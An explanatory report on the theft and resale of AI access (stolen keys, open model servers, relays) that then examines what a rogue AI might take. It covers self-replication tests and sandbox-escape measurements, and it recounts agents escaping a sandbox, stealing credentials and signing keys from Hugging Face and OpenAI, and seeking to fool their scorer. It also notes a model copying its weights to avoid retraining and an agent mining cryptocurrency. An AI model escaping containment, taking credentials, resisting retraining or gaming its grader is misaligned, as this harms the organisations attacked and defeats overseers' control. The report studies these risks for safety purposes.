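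Keys are easy to sell, and a thief who can't find a buyer can still use them. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool on sale in a restricted criminal forum. The buyer enters stolen keys, a budget and a list of targets. An AI model then looks for weaknesses in the targets, and the keys' owners pay for its use. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which the security company Bitsight could not verify. Stolen access also gives hackers some anonymity, since the provider's records lead first to the key's owner.

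Concealability is the exception, because the provider records every request. A thief who expects to be caught soon has good reason to spend the credits quickly, and even more so if the key was in public code, where other thieves may have found it too.

### The decoys and the marketplace

Thieves don't need a key if a company leaves its AI server open. Many organisations run open-weight models on their own machines with free software such as Ollama, and some forget to require a password. Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 publicly reachable Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. Other companies leave a gateway open. A gateway is a server that holds a company's paid keys and passes on requests, so a stranger who reaches it can use the keys without seeing them.

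Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, ran decoys that imitated such servers for 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, report that the decoys recorded about 35,000 attack sessions, some of which they traced to an operation that began with automated scans for open servers. Within two to eight hours of a scan, on average, machines linked to an online marketplace checked which models each server offered and how good their answers were. The marketplace sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 percent below the official price and advertised on Discord and Telegram.

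Only part of the 35,000 sessions belonged to this operation. Cohen and Fogel acknowledge that by late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other tools. The scans are linked to the marketplace by shared infrastructure and timing. This is good evidence that the marketplace's operator was looking for open servers, but weaker evidence about where its customers' answers came from. Most Ollama servers run open-weight models, so hijacking one would not give a reseller access to Claude or GPT, though hijacking an open gateway might. Morin treats the operation as confirmation that LLMjacking has become a business, but relies on Pillar's findings rather than new observations.

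Other researchers have run decoys too. Symantec logged more than 127,000 requests to its decoys over one monitoring period in 2026. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy that received more than 113,000 requests in a month, of which only 23 percent were related to AI. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on a worldwide network of decoys. These totals aren't comparable because one session can contain many requests, and each company uses its own definition of an attack.

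Decoys show how quickly strangers find an open server and what they try there. In the Kaspersky example, a public scanning service found the decoy within three hours, and the first probes for AI models arrived an hour later. But a decoy has no money to lose, so researchers can't use it to estimate victims' losses or how many real companies thieves have robbed. It also misses any key that thieves take through phishing or infostealers. Counting the thieves is difficult too, because one person can use thousands of network addresses and some visitors may be researchers.

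SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reports that somebody had added a decoy to the pool of servers behind a "free" AI service. The decoy then received a customer's session with a coding agent, including the session history and details of the customer's files. The customer, a real programmer, presumably didn't know whose server was receiving the session.

### Stolen access, free trials and the grey market

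Cheap AI access comes from several sources, and only some of it is stolen from a paying customer.

| Kind of access | How the seller gets it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen access | Someone else's key, login session, server or cloud account | The owner of the account or server |
| Trial and credit abuse | New accounts opened to collect free trials or promotional credits | The company giving them away |
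| Grey-market resale | Paid accounts resold against the provider's terms | Often nobody, though the provider can lose money on heavily shared subscriptions |

Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a clear case of credit abuse. A service called Poison Claude stated on its website that it collected accounts with promotional credits and charged customers 5 to 15 percent of the official price per token. One such promotion was a $100 credit for new users of Amazon's cloud. The operators also revealed, through a configuration mistake, that they had 881 users.

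Start-ups can get larger credits. Google offers some of them up to $350,000, and Anthropic up to $100,000. Another reseller claimed that its low prices came from such credits. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* explains that fraudsters use bots to register fake accounts in bulk and then pool the credits. No key is stolen this way, but the cloud company pays for strangers' requests.

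Grey-market resale is milder still. The seller may have paid for every account, in which case the resale breaks the provider's terms but takes nothing from other customers. Some buyers live in countries where the provider doesn't sell its models, while others want a discount, want to stay anonymous, or are companies that distil rival models.

A single relay can mix all three kinds of access, and its customers can't see which one they are using. Price is only a rough guide to the source. Pogorelec reports that one reseller offered GLM, an open-weight model, at $0.053 per million input tokens, while the official service charged $1.12. That 95 percent discount looks suspicious but doesn't prove theft, because anyone may run GLM on their own machines. The seller might be using stolen computing power, running GLM on cheap hardware, or serving a smaller model under GLM's name.

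### What the buyers get

Customers of a relay can't check what they bought as easily as someone who buys a bare key. They can confirm only that they get responses, and two academic studies suggest that these often come from a different model than the one they paid for.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to AI models through their own credentials without documenting where that access comes from. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, mainly by comparing their answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven offerings failed this test, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84 percent through the official service and about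 37 percent through each of the three resellers.

These fingerprints are probabilistic, so a failed test suggests that a seller has swapped the model but doesn't prove it. The sellers are also hard to hold to account, because 15 of the 17 services were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that sold one or both of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked factual questions that the real models get right and several cheaper ones get wrong. Seven of the ten low-priced relays answered differently from the official service on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, a gap this large would appear about 7 percent of the time even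 if price made no difference.

The researchers retested 35 relay-model pairs 11 to 18 days later. The result changed for seven of them, some from normal to suspicious and others the reverse. A buyer who checks a relay once therefore learns little about what it will deliver next week. Changed settings or hidden instructions could also alter the answers, so the test can't identify which model was running.

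Some of the discounts may not be real either. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six relays and found that one charged for the extra tokens. Suppose a relay advertises half the official price but adds 4,200 tokens to a 1,000-token question. The customer then pays for 5,200 tokens at half price, which is 2.6 times what the provider would have charged.

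Neither study established whether any of the access was stolen. Wu and colleagues left out relays that accepted only cryptocurrency or had no English website, so their results are better evidence about the grey market than about criminal forums. Buyers keep coming back despite the doubtful quality, perhaps because a weaker model is good enough for much of what they want, or because they never find out they were given one.

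### What the victim loses and the thief earns

In one case that Google and Mandiant investigated, thieves made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, or at least 17 a second. At an average of 20 cents a call, that would cost more than $100,000. The investigators saw charges above $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves' access.

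Other companies report losses on the same scale. Okta mentions one organisation that lost nearly $1 million, an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits and a software architect who received a bill for $25,000. Unit 42 also describes charges of nearly $1 million. These reports reveal little about the typical loss, because some may refer to the same victims and the investigators would probably not have heard about a theft of $200.

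The thief usually earns much less than the victim loses. If a reseller charges a fraction s of the official price, the victim loses 1/s dollars for each dollar of the reseller's revenue. At discounts of 40 to 60 percent, as in the marketplace that Pillar investigated, that loss is between $1.67 and $2.50.

Flat fees make the gap between what thieves earn and what victims lose much wider. In another of Google's cases, a relay sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while one victim company was billed almost $1 million. Suppose the relay had 900 customers, about as many as Poison Claude, and ran up the whole bill in a month. It would have earned $54,000, and the victim would have lost about $18 for every dollar the thieves took. The relay would have needed more than 16,000 customers to earn as much as the victim lost.

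Customers on an unlimited plan have no reason to limit their use, and the reseller has no reason to make them, since the extra requests cost it nothing. A thief can sell $1,000 worth of AI for $60 until the victim notices, while a legitimate company that did the same would soon go bankrupt.

The reseller also has expenses, such as servers, advertising and perhaps the stolen credentials, so its profit is smaller than its income. Providers sometimes forgive fraudulent charges, though Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of getting their money back.

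### Stolen machines, credits and mining

Some thieves want computing power. An intruder who controls a company's cloud account can rent machines with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, and leave the company to pay. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that someone did this in April 2026 with an access token left exposed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In what appears to be the same break-in, SecurityBrief reports that the intruder turned on AI services, rented machines and asked the cloud provider for a larger GPU allowance.

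Spies also appear to steal computing power. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported suspected activity by UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group that has targeted medical, military and academic research. The group appears to have installed open-weight models inside cloud systems it had already broken into. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, notes that this gave the group free computing power and kept its prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial AI services. Spies probably value the secrecy more than the savings, since a government can afford to rent machines.

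Thieves can't stockpile computing power to sell next month, because a GPU hour that nobody uses is lost. They have to use or sell the time as it passes, or turn it into something they can store.

Thieves can turn stolen computing power into money by mining cryptocurrency. Miners perform the calculations that keep a digital currency running and receive new coins in return. The coins don't expire, and the thief doesn't need to find customers, because the currency's network pays for the calculations no matter whose machine does them. Illicit mining on other people's machines, known as cryptojacking, predates LLMjacking by many years and is still growing. Kaspersky, citing *The Economist*, puts the growth at 20 percent in 2025.

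Mining cryptocurrency on stolen computers earns the thief little compared with what the victim loses. If a machine costs its owner $3 an hour and mines coins worth 15 cents in that time, the victim loses $20 for every dollar the thief earns. When a reseller sells stolen AI access at half price, the victim loses $2 for every dollar the reseller earns, so the reseller would earn ten times as much as the miner from the same stolen bill. Mining still makes sense for a thief who has no customers, or who has broken into ordinary computers too weak to run a good model.

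One group seems to have planned to steal both credentials and computing power. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec ran a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attacker sent it the complete instructions for a hacking agent. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, reports that the attacker instructed the model to find new targets, steal their databases and credentials, and quietly install mining software. The model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The instructions came with about 74 tools, including some for controlling a network of hijacked computers.

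A day later, a request from a different address contained a script for installing a program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero. Symantec's researchers think the script was meant for camera servers. The plan would have charged one victim for the model that directed the attacks and other victims for the electricity used to mine the coins. The decoy carried out none of the instructions, so the researchers could not tell whether the plan would have worked. In September, Google's analysts had said they had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used on real targets.

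A thief can leave stolen promotional credits unused for weeks, but they stay in the provider's accounts, where the provider can cancel them or let them expire. A prepaid balance also limits the loss, whereas a bill paid in arrears may have no limit. However, the owner gets no invoice for spent credits until they run out, so a start-up with $100,000 in credits might notice a theft only when its own programs stop working.

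### How the theft comes to light

Stolen computing time leaves a record, because cloud companies measure everything they charge for. But an account owner who is billed monthly may not notice the theft for weeks, and Unit 42 warns that an intruder with enough permissions on the account can also remove its spending limits and turn off its alerts.

Quotas can expose a thief sooner. Cloud companies usually limit how many GPUs an account may rent until the customer asks for more. A thief who wants many GPUs has to make that request in the victim's name, which gives the provider a chance to ask questions before the machines start. An AI charge at a company that has never used AI is an equally clear warning sign. According to Sugue, Google's analysts advise companies to treat any unauthorised activation of AI services as a critical security incident.

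Theft is harder to notice when the victim uses a lot of AI. Ticong notes that research organisations already use so much computing that an extra AI model may not stand out. A thief's total is the amount stolen each day multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. Suppose a company spends about $50,000 a day on AI, and this normally varies by up to 10 percent. A thief who took $2,000 a day might go unnoticed for a year and take $730,000. One who took $100,000 a day would reach the same total in just over a week, but would probably be noticed sooner.

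Most resellers can't be that patient. They don't know who else has the key, and they can't easily limit customers who have paid for unlimited use. Spies have fewer people to satisfy. Investigators found that one group, UNC6508, had kept its access to some research networks for more than a year and had used an ordinary email-forwarding rule to send itself selected messages during that time.

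## What would a model acting on its own need to take?

An AI model might take things without permission for two reasons. It may be stuck on a task and find something that would help, such as a password that opens a database, in which case it can stop once the task is done. Or it may act as though its goal were to keep running after its developer tries to stop it. It would then need a copy of its weights, machines to run them on, credentials and money, and it would have to keep the machines paid for or hidden indefinitely.

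| Asset | Use to a model stuck on a task | Use to a model trying to keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Its own weights | Almost none | Essential, unless someone else is already running a copy it can use |
| Training data | Useful if it contains the answers | Little |
| Research secrets | Useful if the task concerns them | Little, unless the model is trying to improve itself |
| API keys and other credentials | Often exactly what the model lacks | A way into machines, accounts and other models |
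| Computing credits | Faster results | Time on machines |
| Money | Rarely any | Pays for machines the model can't steal |

### Cheating to finish the task

The way developers train models explains the first motive. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a podcast episode on a study by the nonprofit evaluator METR, explains that training rewards a model for convincing its graders that it has solved a problem, by whatever means it finds. METR reported that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Using somebody else's password is a similar shortcut.

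Anthropic's own monitoring has mostly found the same thing. In an April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals, but had seen that it was willing to misbehave to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions had also tried to hide what they were doing. In September, Anthropic reported violations in fewer than 0.01 percent of the Mythos 5.1 outputs it monitored, and judged that the violations were aimed at completing the user's task.

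### Do most goals make resources useful?

The second motive comes from an older argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. Without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources. It would do this because it can't win games while it is off, and because more computing power would help it play better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, including survival and resources.

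A simple calculation shows why a model's goal hardly seems to matter. Suppose a model can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among nine others. If we rank the ten outcomes at random, shutdown comes first one time in ten. With n outcomes available to a running model, the chance is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks as n grows. Alex Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

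But developers don't choose a model's goals at random. They train models to accept shutdown and stay within their permissions, so the calculation matters only to the extent that this training fails. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that rational agents with random goals would lean towards keeping their desires and towards choices that leave more options open later. But even for these agents, he found no lean towards the rest of Bostrom's list, which includes acquiring resources.

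The argument also assumes an agent that pursues one goal consistently and plans far ahead, but a trained model may have only habits that different situations bring out. If its goal lasts no longer than a conversation, it has no use for next month's computing power. Even a model that does plan ahead consistently might do better not to steal resources, because it could get caught.

This objection may weaken as models change. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers are training models to work for longer without help. A model that has to finish a month-long project has a reason to avoid being off for part of the month. The main dispute is whether that reason ever outweighs the model's training to accept shutdown, and theory alone can't settle it.

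### Weights are useless without machines

The assets that a model needs to keep running are complements, meaning that each is worth little without the others. If g is the amount of chip memory that one copy of the model needs and G is the amount the model controls, the number of copies it can run is

n = w × ⌊G / g⌋,

where w is 1 if it has the weights and 0 if it doesn't, and the brackets mean rounding down. A model with its weights but no chips can run no copies, and neither can a model with a warehouse of chips and no weights.

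Unlike a state service with its own data centre, a rogue model starts without machines or money, so credentials are probably the most useful thing it could take. A cloud account's password can provide machines, storage and a way to pay for them. An API key can make stealing the weights unnecessary if the provider sells access to the same model. The rogue model could then keep running by sending its instructions and notes to that service at the key owner's expense. It would need to carry only a few kilobytes of text, but it would stop running when someone cancelled the key.

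An open-weight model can also get around the problem by downloading its weights, which are free. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, agents did this without anyone suggesting it, getting the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they were on.

A model working inside its developer's network might not need to move any weights either, since the weights and chips are already there. It would only need to be able to start another copy, with or without permission. Researchers call an unauthorised copy like this a rogue deployment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) examined internal agents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. Limiting the data that can leave the network would not prevent this.

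Outside the developer's network, a model would have to steal computing time or pay for it. A single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, can run a 27-billion-parameter model. Air and colleagues put its rental price at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Their largest open model needed two H100 chips, which would cost about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. Running a leading closed model would cost much more.

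Resale value matters to a model only as a way to raise money, and there may be easier ways to do that than selling stolen assets. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examined how AI agents outside anyone's control might get money and chips, and found no decisive barrier to their doing so on a large scale. METR estimated that a 5 percent share of one existing kind of email fraud against businesses would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It was estimating what capable agents could do, and no agent at the time could do all the steps.

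### Can models copy themselves?

Researchers have tested the steps separately for several years. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, which divided self-replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new machines and persisting there. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A pass required only one success in ten tries. If the tries were independent, a model that succeeded on 7 percent of tries would pass more than half the time. RepliBench never required a model to do all the steps in one run.

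Scores on the institute's replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Air and colleagues, working with the research group Palisade Research, then tested the whole process. They put an agent and a set of weights on one machine and a website with one deliberate security flaw on another. They prompted the agent to break into the second machine, get its login details and install a working copy of the model there, including the software that lets it use a computer. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a question.

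The closed models could not access their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba. The results below exclude runs where the agent refused.

| Agent | What it copied | Runs | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
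| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 16 (33%) |

Opus's success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, and both companies have since released stronger models. Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the small Qwen model had less to copy and could hand the copying to a second agent. GPT-5.4's 33 percent success rate also excludes the 46 of 82 runs in which it refused. Counting those would lower the rate to 15 percent.

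The failures are good evidence that weights alone are not enough, since stealing a password was easier for these agents than setting up a model to run. Opus 4.5 got into the second machine in all 37 runs and moved the weights there in 32, but only six of those copies answered a question. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the machine in 30 of its 47 runs and ended with nine working copies.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from a successful copy, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 percent of runs against a second target and 6 percent against a third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with nobody intervening after the first prompt.

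A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one other before somebody shuts it down. If a copy attacks k suitable targets and succeeds with probability p, it leaves kp new copies on average. At a 6 percent success rate, each copy would need to attack about 17 targets. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, so a copy would have enough time. Finding enough suitable targets would probably be the obstacle. The researchers gave the agent each target's address, built the targets to be easy and left out the defences that real companies use. A real target would also need expensive chips, which few machines on the public internet have.

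### Would they try?

In those tests, researchers prompted the agent to copy itself, so the results measure what models can do if they try. Tests of whether they would try are harder to interpret. Air and colleagues review several. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when researchers gave them control of a group of machines and put them under operational pressure. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning they would be replaced.

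The largest effect came from an experiment on Claude 3 Opus. Researchers trained the model on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, then gave it a chance to copy its weights out. It did so in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. This is some evidence for the second motive, since the copy would escape the retraining, but the researchers had created both the threat and the chance to escape it. The UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests, even as models scored higher on them.

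### What models took from outside the sandbox

Anthropic has built a test, Siren, that is closer to ordinary work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach. The sandbox has a deliberate weakness, and something outside it would help the model finish the task. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Siren covers more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of flawed sandbox. The bait is a file, a credential or an imitation internet service. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell the model to leave the sandbox or give it permission to use what is outside. A second, stronger sandbox keeps the models away from real systems.

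Siren separately measures how often a model reaches outside, uses what is there, and uses it without a reasonable belief that this was allowed. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1 percent of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, a model from earlier in the year. On the strictest measure, which Anthropic calls misaligned use, Mythos 5 scored 25.8 percent, Mythos 5.1 scored 12.7 percent, and the newer models scored between 0.6 and 1.6 percent.

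The newer models still explore beyond the sandbox fairly often, but they seldom use what they find. Anthropic isn't certain why, though its researchers think training models to respect boundaries may have helped.

Clear rules also made a large difference. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96 percent when the instructions described the sandbox and its limits and asked the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. Such instructions would presumably be less effective on a model determined to gather resources, although it might still stop if it thought someone was watching.

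That possibility affects how far these results can be trusted. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which would make the 3.1 percent too low. But it may also take more risks because it believes nothing it touches is real.

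Siren's results can't be used to rank assets either. Anthropic chose bait that would help with the task, so the test measures the first motive but hardly measures the second. To learn which asset a model prefers, researchers would have to put several within reach at once, including some irrelevant to the task, and vary how hard each was to get. Anthropic also chose the 1,700 tempting scenarios itself, and it warns that the percentages are not rates of misbehaviour in actual use.

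### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

One reported case fits the second motive better than the first. Researchers linked to Alibaba were using reinforcement learning to train ROME, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer. *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper on the project, reports that a company firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary break-in or a faulty setting, but when they compared the alert times with the training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was running commands. They concluded that the model had diverted GPUs to mining, although it had not been prompted to do so.

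Mining would be a way for a model without customers to make money. It would not have helped with the training tasks, so difficulty with those tasks doesn't explain it. But the paper doesn't establish that ROME was trying to make money. It doesn't report how much was mined or who controlled the account that would have received the coins. An agent whose memory ended with each episode could hardly have spent them. Mining scripts are common in public code, and ROME may have reproduced one or run a program that contained one. The paper treats the behaviour as a side effect of training.

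The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can waste its developer's computing power in a way that looks like theft, but weak evidence that it planned to acquire resources. Publishing the agent's full logs, including where any coins went, would help outsiders judge whether it had such a plan.

### When the target was real

Models have also broken into systems that were not part of any test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then began searching its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred in security exercises built by the same outside partner, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet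 access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence in these incidents, and considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack something. The scan covered many tests and training environments, so its result is reassuring about how often models break into outside systems. But a model that misused a key inside Anthropic's own network might leave no web address for the scan's first stage to find.

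The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual safeguards off and internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The internet access was deliberate, so a configuration mistake doesn't explain these actions. The first motive is more likely, because the model had a specific piece of data to find.

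## What did OpenAI's agents take in the July 2026 intrusion?

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI models taking things from a real organisation. Two long reports on it came out on August 26, 2026. OpenAI's technical report describes what its agents did and when. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. The two reports agree on most of the events but differ on what the agents were looking for.

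### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran each agent in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

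The agents could install software through a shared service. They discovered that they could also use it to leave each other messages, and that flaws in it let them reach the internet. In early July their activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on July 7. Agents were on the internet again by July 8, and on July 11 they got into the systems that run Hugging Face's website.

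Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, where the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which shut them out on July 13. Hugging Face found that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed (Fortune, 2026).

### What they took from other organisations

The table lists what OpenAI says its agents took or used outside the company. The last column is an inference from what the agents did with each item.

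| What they took or used | Date in July | What it gave them | Means or end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked login for an account at a company OpenAI doesn't name | 9 | Storage for files and stolen credentials | Means |
| A machine rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal | 9 | A relay to the internet and a place to run code | Means |
| 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | 10 | Permission to upload files to the site | Means |
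| Hugging Face's own credentials and signing keys | 11–13 | Access to more of its systems | Means |
| Two private test archives, of 16 and 731 megabytes | 12 | Material from a similar security test | End |
| Rows from private datasets, including ten from a set for evaluating models | 11–13 | More test material | Probably an end |
| Four private code repositories | 13 | The code behind parts of Hugging Face's site | Unclear |

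The agents started with credentials that other people had already exposed. In May, agents on unrelated research tasks had found six Hugging Face users' credentials on the internet and used them to set up a relay. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July break-in. On July 10, an agent found 14 more in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. Wijk and colleagues write that this agent found two working credentials, and neither report explains the difference.

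Those users' credentials only allowed agents to act as ordinary customers. Agents then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get the company's own credentials, which gave them access to its cloud accounts, databases, code, internal messaging and private network. They also obtained signing keys, which a service uses to mark credentials as genuine and a thief can use to forge new ones. One agent used a forged credential to download the 731-megabyte archive from a user's account. The agents also took dozens of API keys for other companies' services, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they used them.

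The agents used the Modal customer's machine mainly for its internet connection, which was more flexible than the route through OpenAI's own service. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that nobody had compromised the company's platform, but that the customer had left open an access point through which anyone could run code. This was closer to joyriding than to permanent theft, since the customer still had the machine and the agents needed it only temporarily.

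The two archives came from CyberGym, a security test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. They were small enough to transfer quickly. At one megabyte a second, the larger one would take about 12 minutes, while a terabyte of model weights would take about 12 days.

The code repositories are harder to classify. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software they were supposed to attack or to the scorer, the program that would grade their work. Code could have revealed such a connection, which would make it another means to an end, and it might also have helped the agents find more flaws.

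### What they took from OpenAI

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI describes most of this activity separately because it did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face.

On June 26 agents obtained an administrator's credential for the shared software service. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, it revoked the credentials the agents had been using, but on July 13 agents stole a signing key that let them forge new ones. The most serious events came on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that the earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used it to become administrators again. That day agents also read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

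OpenAI states that the incident did not affect customer data or its products, but agents read 956 secrets, more than any number it gives for credentials taken from Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline shows agents solving an assigned security challenge less than three hours later, so at least some were still working on the test. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests three minutes after that, and eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

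Stolen credentials can also remain useful after the thief loses interest in them. The agents that stole the key had a use for it on July 13, and different agents, running on a different model, found the leftover key material useful six days later.

### Did any agent look for weights?

Neither report describes an agent looking for or copying model weights. The closest is OpenAI's statement that agents inferred Hugging Face might host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks. OpenAI mentions weights only when describing its own response. It had locked down the weights of the research models involved by July 23 and later moved them to restricted storage.

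OpenAI doesn't say whether the weights were out of reach, or whether any of the 956 secrets could have helped an agent get to them. Wijk and colleagues don't discuss weights, but they had agreed with OpenAI not to examine how far the agents had got into anyone's systems. Hugging Face said in July that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site, but that doesn't show whether any weights were stolen. Anyone may download the public models, and a thief could copy a private one without tampering with anything.

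OpenAI did not mention stolen weights, which is modest evidence that the agents ignored them. It listed even small items, such as ten rows from a dataset, so it would probably have mentioned a stolen model if it had found one. Weights would also have helped little with the test. One agent sought a restricted dataset of attempts at CyberGym tasks by GLM-5, an open-weight model. It could have downloaded GLM-5 for free, but it needed the record of how the model had approached those tasks.

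None of this shows what the same agents would take if weights were useful to them. Wijk and colleagues also left open whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

### Answers or clues about the scorer?

OpenAI concluded that the agents were cheating by looking for the solutions to their tasks. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 remained unsolved by any model after many attempts, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

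Wijk and colleagues think that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face for a different reason, hoping that private data there would show how their tasks were scored so that they could fool the scorer. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a flag, a secret string meant to prove it had broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag.

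OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. They broke into another company partly to learn how to get past one.

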